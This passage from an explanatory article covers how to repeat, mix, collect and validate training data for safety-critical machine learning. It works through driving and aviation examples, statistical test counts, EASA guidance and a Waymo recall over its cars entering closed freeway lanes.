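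Too much repetition can also harm the model as a whole. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training data and varied how often each one appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. For the largest model, the worst case was equivalent to wasting about a third of the computation.

Sedova and colleagues also tested using data that match the target less closely instead of repeating scarce data. They ranked web documents by quality. Repeating the best 1% gave a final loss of 2.80, while using a broader band from roughly the top 10% gave 2.33. The carmaker could add images taken at dusk instead of repeating its 100 night images more often, if dusk looks enough like night.

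### Calculating a mixture

Developers can also fit a formula to small training runs and use it to calculate the best mixture for a large one. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) describes the general approach for languages, which is to predict the loss in each language for any mixture, weight each language by its importance, and choose the mixture with the lowest weighted loss.

Such formulas have to discount repeated text. Sedova and colleagues assume that $r$ passes over $U$ unique tokens are worth

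$$U\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

new tokens, where $r_1$ comes from the fit. If $r_1$ is 10, four passes are worth 3.6 times the original text, 20 passes are worth 9.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 11 times. Longpre and colleagues use the same curve in a different notation, and add terms for text in other languages. The terms for particular related languages made a clear difference when they predicted the loss of new mixtures, raising the share of variation explained from 66% to 82%.

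Chai and Xiong point out that heavy repetition can be harmful, whereas this curve only allows repeated text to become worthless. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, a model trained on repeated text ended with a higher loss than one trained on the same text once. A formula that added a penalty for repetition had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for one that only discounted repeated text.

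The calculated mixtures are also far from perfect. Sedova and colleagues compared the mixtures their formula recommended with the best ones found by experiment. In the median case, following the formula wasted 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for a formula that treated repeated text as new.

More elaborate methods don't always do better than simple ones. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared UniMax with UtiliMax, which calculates a mixture from estimates of each data source's usefulness. In the longest runs, UniMax had a slightly lower loss on science questions (1.37 against 1.39) and translation (2.07 against 2.17), while UtiliMax had a slightly lower loss on mathematics (0.99 against 1.01), programming (0.93 against 0.95) and general knowledge (1.43 against 1.44). UniMax did no better than a temperature of 3.33 on Choi and colleagues'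 five languages. When Li and colleagues lowered the temperature in many small steps, the loss was higher in all four languages than with Cooldown's single switch.

Simple rules may do well because the exact number of passes often matters little. Sedova and colleagues found that a wide range of repeat counts gave a loss at least as low as the best achievable with 10% less computation, and the range was widest for the smallest datasets. But a larger mistake can do real harm. In Wang and Kanamori's 520-million-parameter model, 16 passes instead of 8 raised the loss by about 0.5 and doubled the length of training. Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to choose three candidate repeat counts and testing only those at full size. For medical and legal text, the best of the seven repeat counts tested was among the three candidates at both 200 and 520 million parameters.

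## Finding gaps in coverage and deciding what to collect

Repeating scarce data eventually stops helping, and developers then need new examples. They can look for gaps before training by comparing their data with a description of the conditions in which the system must work. How many examples they should collect from each condition depends on how much each new example would lower the error.

### Listing parameters and counting examples

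The comparison starts with a list of the parameters that define the ODD and the permitted range of each. Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters into environmental (such as temperature or brightness), operational (such as altitude and speed) and system health (such as whether the system has to work with a failed sensor). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a tabular language for writing such lists.

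Leaving a parameter off the list can hide a gap in coverage. Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" if they lie inside every listed range but would fall outside the ODD if the engineers had listed one more parameter. If the carmaker lists light and weather but not the state of the lens, a night image taken through a cracked lens counts as an ordinary night image.

The engineers then divide each range into bins and count the examples in each combination of bins. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests this in its 2024 guidance on machine learning and describes each combination as a small box, or hypercube, with one dimension per parameter.

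Counting each parameter separately can miss gaps in how conditions combine. Suppose the carmaker has 100 night images and 1,500 images of rain, but all the rain fell by day. Night and rain both look covered, yet no image shows rain at night. Counting every full combination would reveal such gaps, but there are far too many combinations to fill. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and the carmaker's 10,100 images could fill at most 0.1% of them. Counting pairs is a workable compromise. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 counts. A pairwise count would reveal the missing rain at night, but it could miss a gap that involves three parameters, such as rain at night on an unlit road.

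### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if every required condition is present, and representative if the conditions occur in the right proportions. EASA asks for both in the training, validation and test data.

For simple parameters such as time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests of whether the data match the expected distribution. The chi-square test compares the observed count $O$ in each bin with the expected count $E$ and adds up $(O-E)^2/E$. At 20% exposure, the carmaker should have 2,020 night images among its 10,100, but it has 100. The sum is about 2,281, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes a similar comparison for continuous quantities, using the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

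Completeness and representativeness conflict when a condition is rare. If freezing fog has an exposure of one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 images from the road has a 37% chance of containing none. The chi-square sum is then only about 1, so the test does not flag a dataset that lacks the condition entirely. The carmaker would need 100,000 random images to expect 100 of fog. If it instead adds 100 fog images to its existing data, fog's share of the dataset is ten times its share of real driving, and the same test rejects the dataset even though it is more complete.

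The carmaker can avoid this problem by choosing how many images to collect from each condition and sampling at random within it. If it knows what share of driving happens in each condition, it can weight the condition errors by those shares to get the average error on the road. The mix of images *within* fog still has to match the proportions on the road, because the carmaker can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

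Images are harder to check for coverage than single parameters. EASA points out that nobody can codify every possible background, so matching brightness and time of day might not be enough. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by the MLEAP Consortium for EASA, describes trials of many methods on tables, images and speech. No method was sufficient alone, all needed expert analysis, and the speech trials gave no helpful results.

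### A coverage check for collision avoidance

EASA's guidance leaves open how an engineer should demonstrate completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no dangerous difference.
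2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether physics fixes the relation or the engineers have to estimate it from data.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or don't matter for safety.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
5. Calculate the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one tested scenario.
6. Turn the empty combinations into new scenarios, run them and count again, until none is empty.

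They applied it to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 options). That makes 55,296,000 combinations. Ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level leaves 192,000.

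Physics removes more. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that could still lead to one is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}$$

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered just 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The earlier simulations had other purposes, so the low figure isn't surprising, but it shows how little the size of a dataset says about its coverage.

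Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but that claim seems too strong. Two aircraft that are 50 feet apart and separating at 100 feet per minute are only 67 feet apart ten seconds later, which is a near collision by the 100-foot definition. The procedure drops this encounter because the aircraft are moving apart. The assumption of level flight also leaves out every encounter with a climbing or descending aircraft.

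Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage would be necessary but not sufficient for safety. A combination of conditions counts as covered once one scenario includes it, even if the system gives the wrong advice in that scenario. Engineers can count training data in the same way, but one example per combination is rarely enough to learn from. The drone maker's best estimate in strong wind came from averaging about 60 flights.

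### Whether the network makes the same distinctions

This counting assumes that the conditions people describe are the ones that affect the network. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that they may not be. A network processes arrays of numbers, and its mistakes can depend on distinctions that nobody would think to list. In their example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. Fog and rain are difficult for people but not necessarily for a network. Ryan and McDermid fear that a detailed human description creates false confidence, and they would rather examine the trained network to find out where it works. They don't yet know how feasible that is.

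Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. Sometimes the share made no difference to accuracy on that group. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate on older patients when the fine-tuning data contained none of them. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on no images from that source.

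How differently the network represented the two groups internally helped predict whether a group would benefit from a larger share of the training data. It was a better predictor than the group's rarity in the original data or the model's poor initial performance on it, neither of which reliably led to a benefit. Alloula and colleagues measured this difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of having an internal representation in any given set. They calculated it separately for each correct answer and averaged the results. The distance is 0 when the two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

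They also prove a limit for the case in which engineers retrain only the last layer. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each answer, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most

$$2\varepsilon + \text{the change in overall accuracy}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the same overall accuracy, no rebalancing can gain a group more than four percentage points.

In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The distances between the groups' representations had predicted this order. The carmaker could measure the distance between its detector's representations of day and night images before recording more. But the estimate tends to be too high in small samples, so a rare condition can look more distinct than it is. The experiments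 also kept the total amount of data fixed while changing each group's share, and Alloula and colleagues leave open what happens when the total grows.

### Dividing a collection budget

Suppose the carmaker can afford $N$ new training examples in total. Let the error in condition $c$ follow a learning curve, $a_c n_c^{-b} + d_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of examples from that condition. Let $p_c$ be the condition's exposure and $k_c$ the cost of an error there. The aim is to minimise

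$$\sum_c p_c k_c\left(a_c n_c^{-b} + d_c\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_c n_c = N$$

One more example in condition $c$ lowers this sum by about $b\,p_c k_c a_c n_c^{-(b+1)}$. If that gain were larger in one condition than in another, the carmaker could do better by moving an example across. At the best split the gains are therefore equal, which means

$$n_c = N\,\frac{(p_c k_c a_c)^{1/(b+1)}}{\sum_j (p_j k_j a_j)^{1/(b+1)}}$$

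Take two conditions with exposures of 99% and 1%, the same learning curve with $b = 1/2$, and a budget of 10,000 examples. The common condition should get $99^{2/3} \approx 21.4$ times as many examples as the rare one, which leaves about 446 for the rare one. If errors there cost ten times as much, the ratio falls to $9.9^{2/3} \approx 4.6$ and the rare condition gets about 1,780. If the carmaker wants the highest condition error to be as low as possible, it has to make the two errors equal, so each condition gets half. With $a_c = 1$ and leaving out the floor $d_c$, the errors are:

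| Aim | Rare examples | Error, rare | Error, common | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match exposure | 100 | 0.100 | 0.0101 | 0.0109 |
| Lowest average error | 446 | 0.047 | 0.0102 | 0.0106 |
| Lowest average cost, rare errors cost ten times as much | 1,782 | 0.024 | 0.0110 | 0.0112 |
| Lowest worst-condition error | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |

Going from 100 rare examples to 1,782 cuts the rare error by about three-quarters and raises the average error by only 2%. A carmaker that gives the rare condition any more weight than its exposure alone would can therefore greatly reduce the error there with little increase in the average.

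The split depends on how steep the curves are. With $b = 0.2$, where extra data helps slowly, average error is lowest when the rare condition gets only about 213 examples, compared with 913 when $b = 1$. If each example from condition $c$ costs $q_c$, the same rule applies with $p_c k_c a_c / q_c$ in place of $p_c k_c a_c$, and the budget limits total spending instead of the number of examples.

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove this rule for the case where all errors are equally serious. They add a term to each group's learning curve for what the group gains from the total amount of data across all groups. With a fixed budget, that term is the same for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. They conclude that if the groups have equal curves, any group that makes up less than an equal share of the population should get at least its population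 share of the data, even when the only goal is a low average error.

### Estimating the curves from a pilot

Rolf and colleagues tried different ways of splitting the training data between groups on five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and census records. The average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of splits, while the errors for individual groups often changed a lot. On the lesion photographs, the average error rose sharply once patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the training data. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group's share was very small, but they helped less than a good split.

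The learning curves are unknown before collection, so Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study. They drew 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, fitted a curve for each genre, and used the curves to choose the split that would minimise the higher of the two errors. They then drew between 5,000 and 40,000 new reviews with that split. Over ten trials, the worse genre's error was lower on average than with an equal split or a split that matched the population, and the overall error was no higher.

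The recommended splits were very unstable, however. Across the ten pilots, one genre's recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for 5,000 new reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000. A pilot can show which condition needs more data, but extrapolating to eight times its size is close to guesswork. A carmaker would do better to collect data in several rounds and refit the curves after each.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, use fitted curves to choose driving clips from a large pool. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the pool into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each. Small training runs then show how the driving score improves as clips from group $i$ are added, and the method fits the curve

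$$\text{gain}_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the most that the group can contribute and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly its contribution runs out. The method then adds one clip at a time from whichever group promises the largest next gain.

For example, suppose night clips can add up to 2 points with $\tau = 100$, and day clips up to 5 points with $\tau = 5{,}000$. The first night clip adds 0.02 points and the first day clip adds 0.001. The method selects about 300 night clips before the next one would add no more than a day clip. After that, it selects one night clip for every 50 day clips.

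MOSAIC did better than simple baselines with up to 82% less added data, and it matched training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips. But it treats the groups' gains as independent, so it ignores any improvement in daytime driving from training on night clips. It also maximises one overall score, so a condition that hardly appears in the validation data gets little weight, however dangerous it is.

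### Mining driving logs

A company with a fleet on the road may already have the rare images it needs, but most of its logs show routine driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) notes that behaviour such as driving straight dominates driving data. Searching the logs for rare scenarios seems worthwhile because, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding such scenarios is more effective than sampling at random.

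*WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, searches logs covering millions of miles for situations such as construction zones, cyclists and debris on the road, using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 30-second clips from 1 to 10. Routine driving gets 1 or 2, unusual conditions that don't affect the car's behaviour get 3 or 4, and an imminent collision gets 9 or 10.

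Such a scale finds rare *events*, but it doesn't necessarily fill gaps in rare *conditions*. An uneventful drive down an unlit road would get a 4 at best, yet the carmaker needs those images to train its detector to recognize an empty verge at night.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a score based on counts. If $n_e$ of $N$ images contain an element $e$, such as a type of object, its rarity is

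$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. In 10,000 images, something that appears in 10 scores about 6.9 and something that appears in half of them about 0.7. The image's score is the sum over its elements, with a correction so that crowded scenes don't win by sheer number. A rare combination of common elements, such as rain at night, still gets a low score.

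Mining also leaves many clips to check. Suppose 1,000 of a million clips show freezing fog, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 clips with fog and 9,990 without, so only about 8% of the flagged clips show fog. Reviewing 10,890 clips is still far less work than reviewing a million. But the 100 clips that the filter missed may well be the ones in which fog is hardest to recognise, and the carmaker's training data would then lack them too.

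### Recording and simulating

When the logs contain too few images taken at night or in fog, the carmaker can send drivers out to record more. This costs more per image, but the carmaker can add a second sensor or stage scenes to help with labelling. The drivers should cover many roads and many nights. Carmakers usually simulate conditions that are too dangerous or too rare to record on demand.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTron-Sim*, started from the driving dataset nuScenes, in which 12% of the examples are from night. They built a simulated dataset with 41% night examples, more rain, more turns and 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as pedestrians stepping into the road. Their full system reduced the distance between the planned and the recorded path by 48% in difficult real scenarios, and the collision rate by 46%.

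The data alone don't explain this improvement. When Xiao and colleagues added simulated data to the training of VAD, an older driving model, the distance between planned and recorded paths in difficult scenarios fell by only about 1%. Training a multimodal language model on a simple mix of real and simulated data reduced its distance from 1.03 to 0.91 metres. The full system also receives a sentence stating whether each example is real or simulated, and information about camera positions. The tests used recorded drives, so they don't show how the car would behave once its own actions changed the scene.

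*M4World* (2026) describes a video generator that adapts to a rare case, such as a truck hauling trees, from only a few real clips. Training a detector on the generated clips substantially improved detection of such trucks and left ordinary detection about the same.

Simulated data reduce variance but add bias, much as partial pooling does. An average over unlimited simulated measurements has almost no variance, but its squared bias is $\delta^2$ if the simulator is off by $\delta$. An average over $n$ real measurements has variance $s^2/n$, so the simulated average has a lower mean squared error only when $n$ is below $s^2/\delta^2$. A rough simulator may therefore help a great deal when there are 100 real night images but could do harm when there are 10,000.

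### Discarding common data

Removing redundant day images lets the carmaker spend more of its labelling and computing budget on rarer conditions, although the removal itself adds no information about the night. MOSAIC's 42% saving suggests that there is often plenty to remove.

Removing data can improve a model. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 training images of skin lesions from several studies, of which 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. When they left that study out of training, the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 90.5% of the time in images from the other studies, up from 89.0%. Including the large study had shifted the balance of labels in the training data away from the balance in the other studies.

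A common pruning method removes images that a general-purpose network represents almost identically. The network might also represent two nearly black images of different unlit roads this way, so the carmaker should apply the filter separately within each condition and leave scarce conditions unpruned.

### When more data does not help

New examples mainly reduce variance. If the engineers keep the same rigid model, even unlimited night images would leave the carmaker's detector with the 0.11 of night error that comes from noise and bias.

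Always collecting from the condition with the highest error can raise the lowest accuracy among groups, as in work by Abernethy and colleagues (2020) that Rolf and colleagues cite. But if the error is higher at night because of noise, this policy would collect data only at night, just as group DRO can keep moving weight to a noisy condition. The allocation rule for the average avoids this problem because it depends on $a_c$, the part of the error that data can remove, and not on the floor $d_c$.

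More data also does little if it repeats old variety. Let each drive supply $m$ frames, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between frames from the same drive. For estimating an average, $n$ frames are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 1,000 night frames from ten drives are worth about 20. Taking another 1,000 frames from the same ten drives leaves the figure at about 20, while ten new drives of 100 frames each would double it. If the carmaker had spread the original 1,000 frames over 100 drives, they would have been worth about 180.

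## What safety validation has to show in each condition

Better data can make a system safer, but someone still has to show that it is safe enough to use. People often argue for this from average test results:

1. The test data mirror real use.
2. The average failure rate on the test data is low.
3. Therefore the system is safe in every condition.

Suppose the carmaker fits its pedestrian detector to a delivery van that drives at night only 1% of the time. The detector fails in 0.1% of tests by day and 5% of tests at night. If the test data mirror this use, the average failure rate is

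$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% = 0.149\%$$

Both premises are true, yet the detector fails one time in twenty at night.

### Where the argument breaks down

An average failure rate puts only a loose limit on the rate in a rare condition. Let $F$ be the average rate, $F_c$ the rate in condition $c$ and $p_c$ that condition's exposure. The other conditions can't have negative failure rates, so $p_c F_c \le F$, which gives

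$$F_c \le \frac{F}{p_c}$$

For the van at night, the limit is 0.149%/0.01 = 14.9%. The average failure rate must be below 0.001% to guarantee a night failure rate below 0.1%.

How well the test data match real use can also change. If the van's rounds move into the evening and night driving rises to 10%, the average failure rate rises to 0.59%, even though the detector's failure rate in each condition is unchanged.

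A test set that exactly mirrors the van's use is still a poor check of performance at night. Out of 3,000 cases, about 30 are at night. If the true failure rate at night is 5%, there is a 21% chance that none of those 30 fails.

A low measured failure rate also means little if the tests are not independent. A thousand night frames from ten drives may provide only as much information as about 20 independent frames, as in the earlier calculation for correlated frames. The tests must also be new to the engineers. EASA warns that correcting the data or training settings after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

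### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose the detector has a failure rate of $p$ at night. The chance that it passes $n$ independent night tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 300 failure-free tests, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of tests they need:

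| Highest acceptable failure rate at night | Failure-free night tests | Tests that mirror use, with 1% at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 million |

Choosing the test conditions therefore reduces the work a hundredfold compared with waiting for night cases to occur at their natural rate.

A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true night failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, it gets through 2,995 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. Engineers can also design the test to permit a few failures. For the same 0.1% limit, a test that permits one failure needs about 4,740 cases, and one that permits three needs about 7,750. They have to choose the number of permitted failures before testing, because adding cases until the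 result looks good makes the 95% confidence level invalid.

Partial pooling could reduce these numbers by using the day results as evidence about the night. But that assumes the two failure rates are similar, which is what the night tests are supposed to establish.

The average failure rate for a condition can also hide a higher rate within part of it. If unlit roads make up 20% of night driving, a night failure rate below 0.1% still allows a rate of nearly 0.5% on unlit roads. No statistical rule determines when to stop dividing conditions into smaller ones, so the carmaker needs a reason to think a division matters, such as a known weakness of the camera or a high risk of serious injury.

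### Severity and exposure

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the van drives faster on empty roads at night, so a missed pedestrian there suffers ten times as much harm on average. Night causes about a third of the van's failures but 83% of the expected harm:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 5\% \times 10}{0.99 \times 0.1\% \times 1 + 0.01 \times 5\% \times 10} \approx 0.83$$

If the carmaker wants each failure limit to reflect this, the night limit has to be ten times stricter than the day limit. Meeting a night limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 night tests without a failure.

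Whether exposure should also count is more contentious. One argument for counting it is that a regulator wants fewer injuries in total, and money spent on a condition that hardly ever occurs might prevent more injuries elsewhere. But the van's exposure differs from a pedestrian's. Someone who walks home from a late shift meets the van only after dark, so the relevant failure rate for that person is 5%. A separate limit for the night protects them in a way that a low average caused by safe daytime driving does not.

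### The cost of testing many conditions

With 20 conditions, the carmaker needs 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 failure-free tests to show that the failure rate in each is below 0.1%. Even a very good detector would probably fail at least once. If its true failure rate were 0.01% in every condition, it would fail about six times on average in that many tests, and its chance of having no failures would be about 0.25%. Allowing up to three failures in each condition raises this detector's chance of passing in all 20 to about 85%, but requires about 155,000 tests in total.

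Whether the carmaker needs to correct for multiple testing, as in the search for conditions with high error, depends on what it does with the results. It needs no correction if it will release the detector only after a pass in all 20 conditions. A detector that exceeds the limit in one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing in all 20 is also at most 5%.

Each condition needs more tests if the carmaker releases the detector for whichever conditions it passes. Suppose the failure rate is just over the limit in all 20 conditions. On average, the detector will pass in one of them by luck, and the carmaker will approve the detector for it. Keeping the chance of any such mistake below 5% requires 99.75% confidence in each condition, which takes 5,989 failure-free tests instead of 2,995.

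### Prediction intervals that hold only on average

Some systems report a range instead of a single prediction. The drone maker might want its model to say that a flight will draw between 180 and 220 watts, and to be right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to build such ranges around the output of any model:

1. Set aside $n$ flights that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
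2. For each of these flights, calculate the absolute difference between the predicted and the measured power.
3. Sort the differences and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses, here 10%.
4. For each new flight, report the prediction plus or minus that difference.

If the new flight comes from the same mix as the calibration flights, its difference is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 90%. The argument makes no assumption about the model, so it applies to a large neural network as well as to local averages.

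But the guarantee concerns the average over all flights. Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 watts in calm air and 30 watts in strong wind, and 1% of flights take place in strong wind. With a large calibration set, the method gives these ranges:

| How the drone maker calibrates | Range in calm air | Correct in calm air | Range in strong wind | Correct in strong wind |
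|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flights together | ±16.7 W | 90.5% | ±16.7 W | 42% |
| Each condition separately | ±16.4 W | 90% | ±49.3 W | 90% |

The shared range meets the 90% target overall, although it is wrong more than half the time in strong wind. If strong wind later makes up 20% of flights, the range's overall success rate falls to about 81%. Separate calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, repeats the four steps within each condition. Its guarantee holds in each condition, however often that condition occurs.

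Separate calibration needs enough data from every condition. The method gives a finite range only if $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration flights in that condition and $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate. A 90% range therefore needs at least 9 calibration flights in strong wind, and a 99.9% range needs at least 999. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with 100 flights in strong wind, the success rate of the drone maker's range typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee also averages over all strong-wind flights, so the range may still fail badly in sudden gusts.

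### Bias and variance in the aviation guidance

EASA is unusual in asking about bias and variance by name. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. This guidance is early and not yet binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

Under Objective LM-07-SL, the company should account for the bias–variance trade-off when it chooses a family of models. EASA suggests a family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high. It notes that companies usually select the model with the lowest validation error, but may choose a simpler one that still performs well enough. The comparison uses the whole validation set. In the drone example, choosing a model this way gave a window far too narrow for strong wind, and a company could do the same while following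 this guidance.

In its guidance, EASA recommends retraining on resampled data to estimate bias and variance, but it doesn't ask engineers to check them by condition. That check would add fairly little work, because the engineers can train the models once and then group the test predictions by condition.

Objective LM-08 then requires the bias and variance of the selected model to meet limits the company set in advance. EASA defines bias as the mean of the training error, which it calls the in-sample error, and variance as the statistical variance of that error.

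These definitions are not the usual ones, and they can give misleading results. A network that fits every training image has zero training error, so these definitions give it zero bias and zero variance even if it misses many pedestrians at night. The drone's window shows a milder form of the problem. At the shared width, the model overfit in strong wind, so its training error was lower there than in calm air, although its error on new flights was higher.

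EASA also doesn't specify whether the variance is over training examples or repeated training runs. Variance over examples measures how unevenly the errors are spread. Variance over training runs measures how much the training error changes from run to run, but that error can stay at zero while the predictions for new night images change completely.

Other objectives fill part of this gap. LM-09 requires an evaluation on test data. LM-11 covers the learning algorithm's stability when training examples are replaced, labels are wrong or the random starting weights change, which is much closer to variance in the statistical sense. LM-06 requires the company to assess the effects of pruning but doesn't mention conditions, even though the worst losses in the pruning experiments were often confined to a few classes.

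### Stability, coverage and guaranteed bounds

LM-12 requires the company to verify that small input disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't disrupt the trained model's output anywhere in the operational design domain, in ordinary cases or edge cases. A stable output can still be wrong, as when a model answers "no person" for every dark image. LM-13 adds tests in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, but sets no minimum number of tests or failure rate for each condition.

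Under DM-08, the company should verify that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, and under LM-16 it should confirm that it has completed its verification of the trained model. One possible measure of completeness is whether the tests cover every pairwise combination of ODD parameter values. With ten parameters of five bins each, 50 well-chosen tests can cover every combination twice. But two failure-free tests show only that the failure rate for a combination is below 78%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% for every combination takes about 75,000 evenly distributed, failure-free tests, because each combination occurs in only one test out of 25.

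LM-04 asks for a mathematical guarantee on how far the error in use can exceed the training error. EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With $n$ training examples, the gap $G$ satisfies

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 23 percentage points. Getting it down to 0.1 points would take about 1.7 billion examples, and large neural networks have far more than 100 parameters. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. It suggests using a large test set instead, which gives bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity. The rule of three is a bound of this kind. In either case, the guarantee applies to the mix of conditions from which the examples came, so a bound for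 the night needs examples from the night.

### From guidance to rules

EASA has started to turn its guidance into regulation. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and ways to comply with them. The agency published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation lasted three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, as Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported. In 2026 EASA also invited comments by 12 August on a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper.

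EASA explains that the 2025 proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must use data that are sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where the system will be used. They must also give the expected accuracy in their instructions, along with any known circumstances that may affect it. A carmaker could satisfy this wording by disclosing that darkness reduces accuracy. The Act sets no maximum failure rate at night, and it applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through the EU's rules for those sectors.

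The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated cars calls for manufacturers to set safety targets for the ODD, and gives an indicative combined limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Because the limit covers all conditions together, a condition that makes up 1% of operating hours could have a hundred times that death rate without breaking it. Showing from driving alone that this condition itself meets the limit would take about 30 million hours in it without a death, or 3 billion hours of ordinary driving. Nobody can do this before release, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation, staged tests and an analysis of what could go wrong.

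### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo has far more driving data than most companies, and its driverless taxis have a strong overall safety record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates on its safety page that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

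Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists 13 events in which its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone.

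Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction and let remote staff help more.

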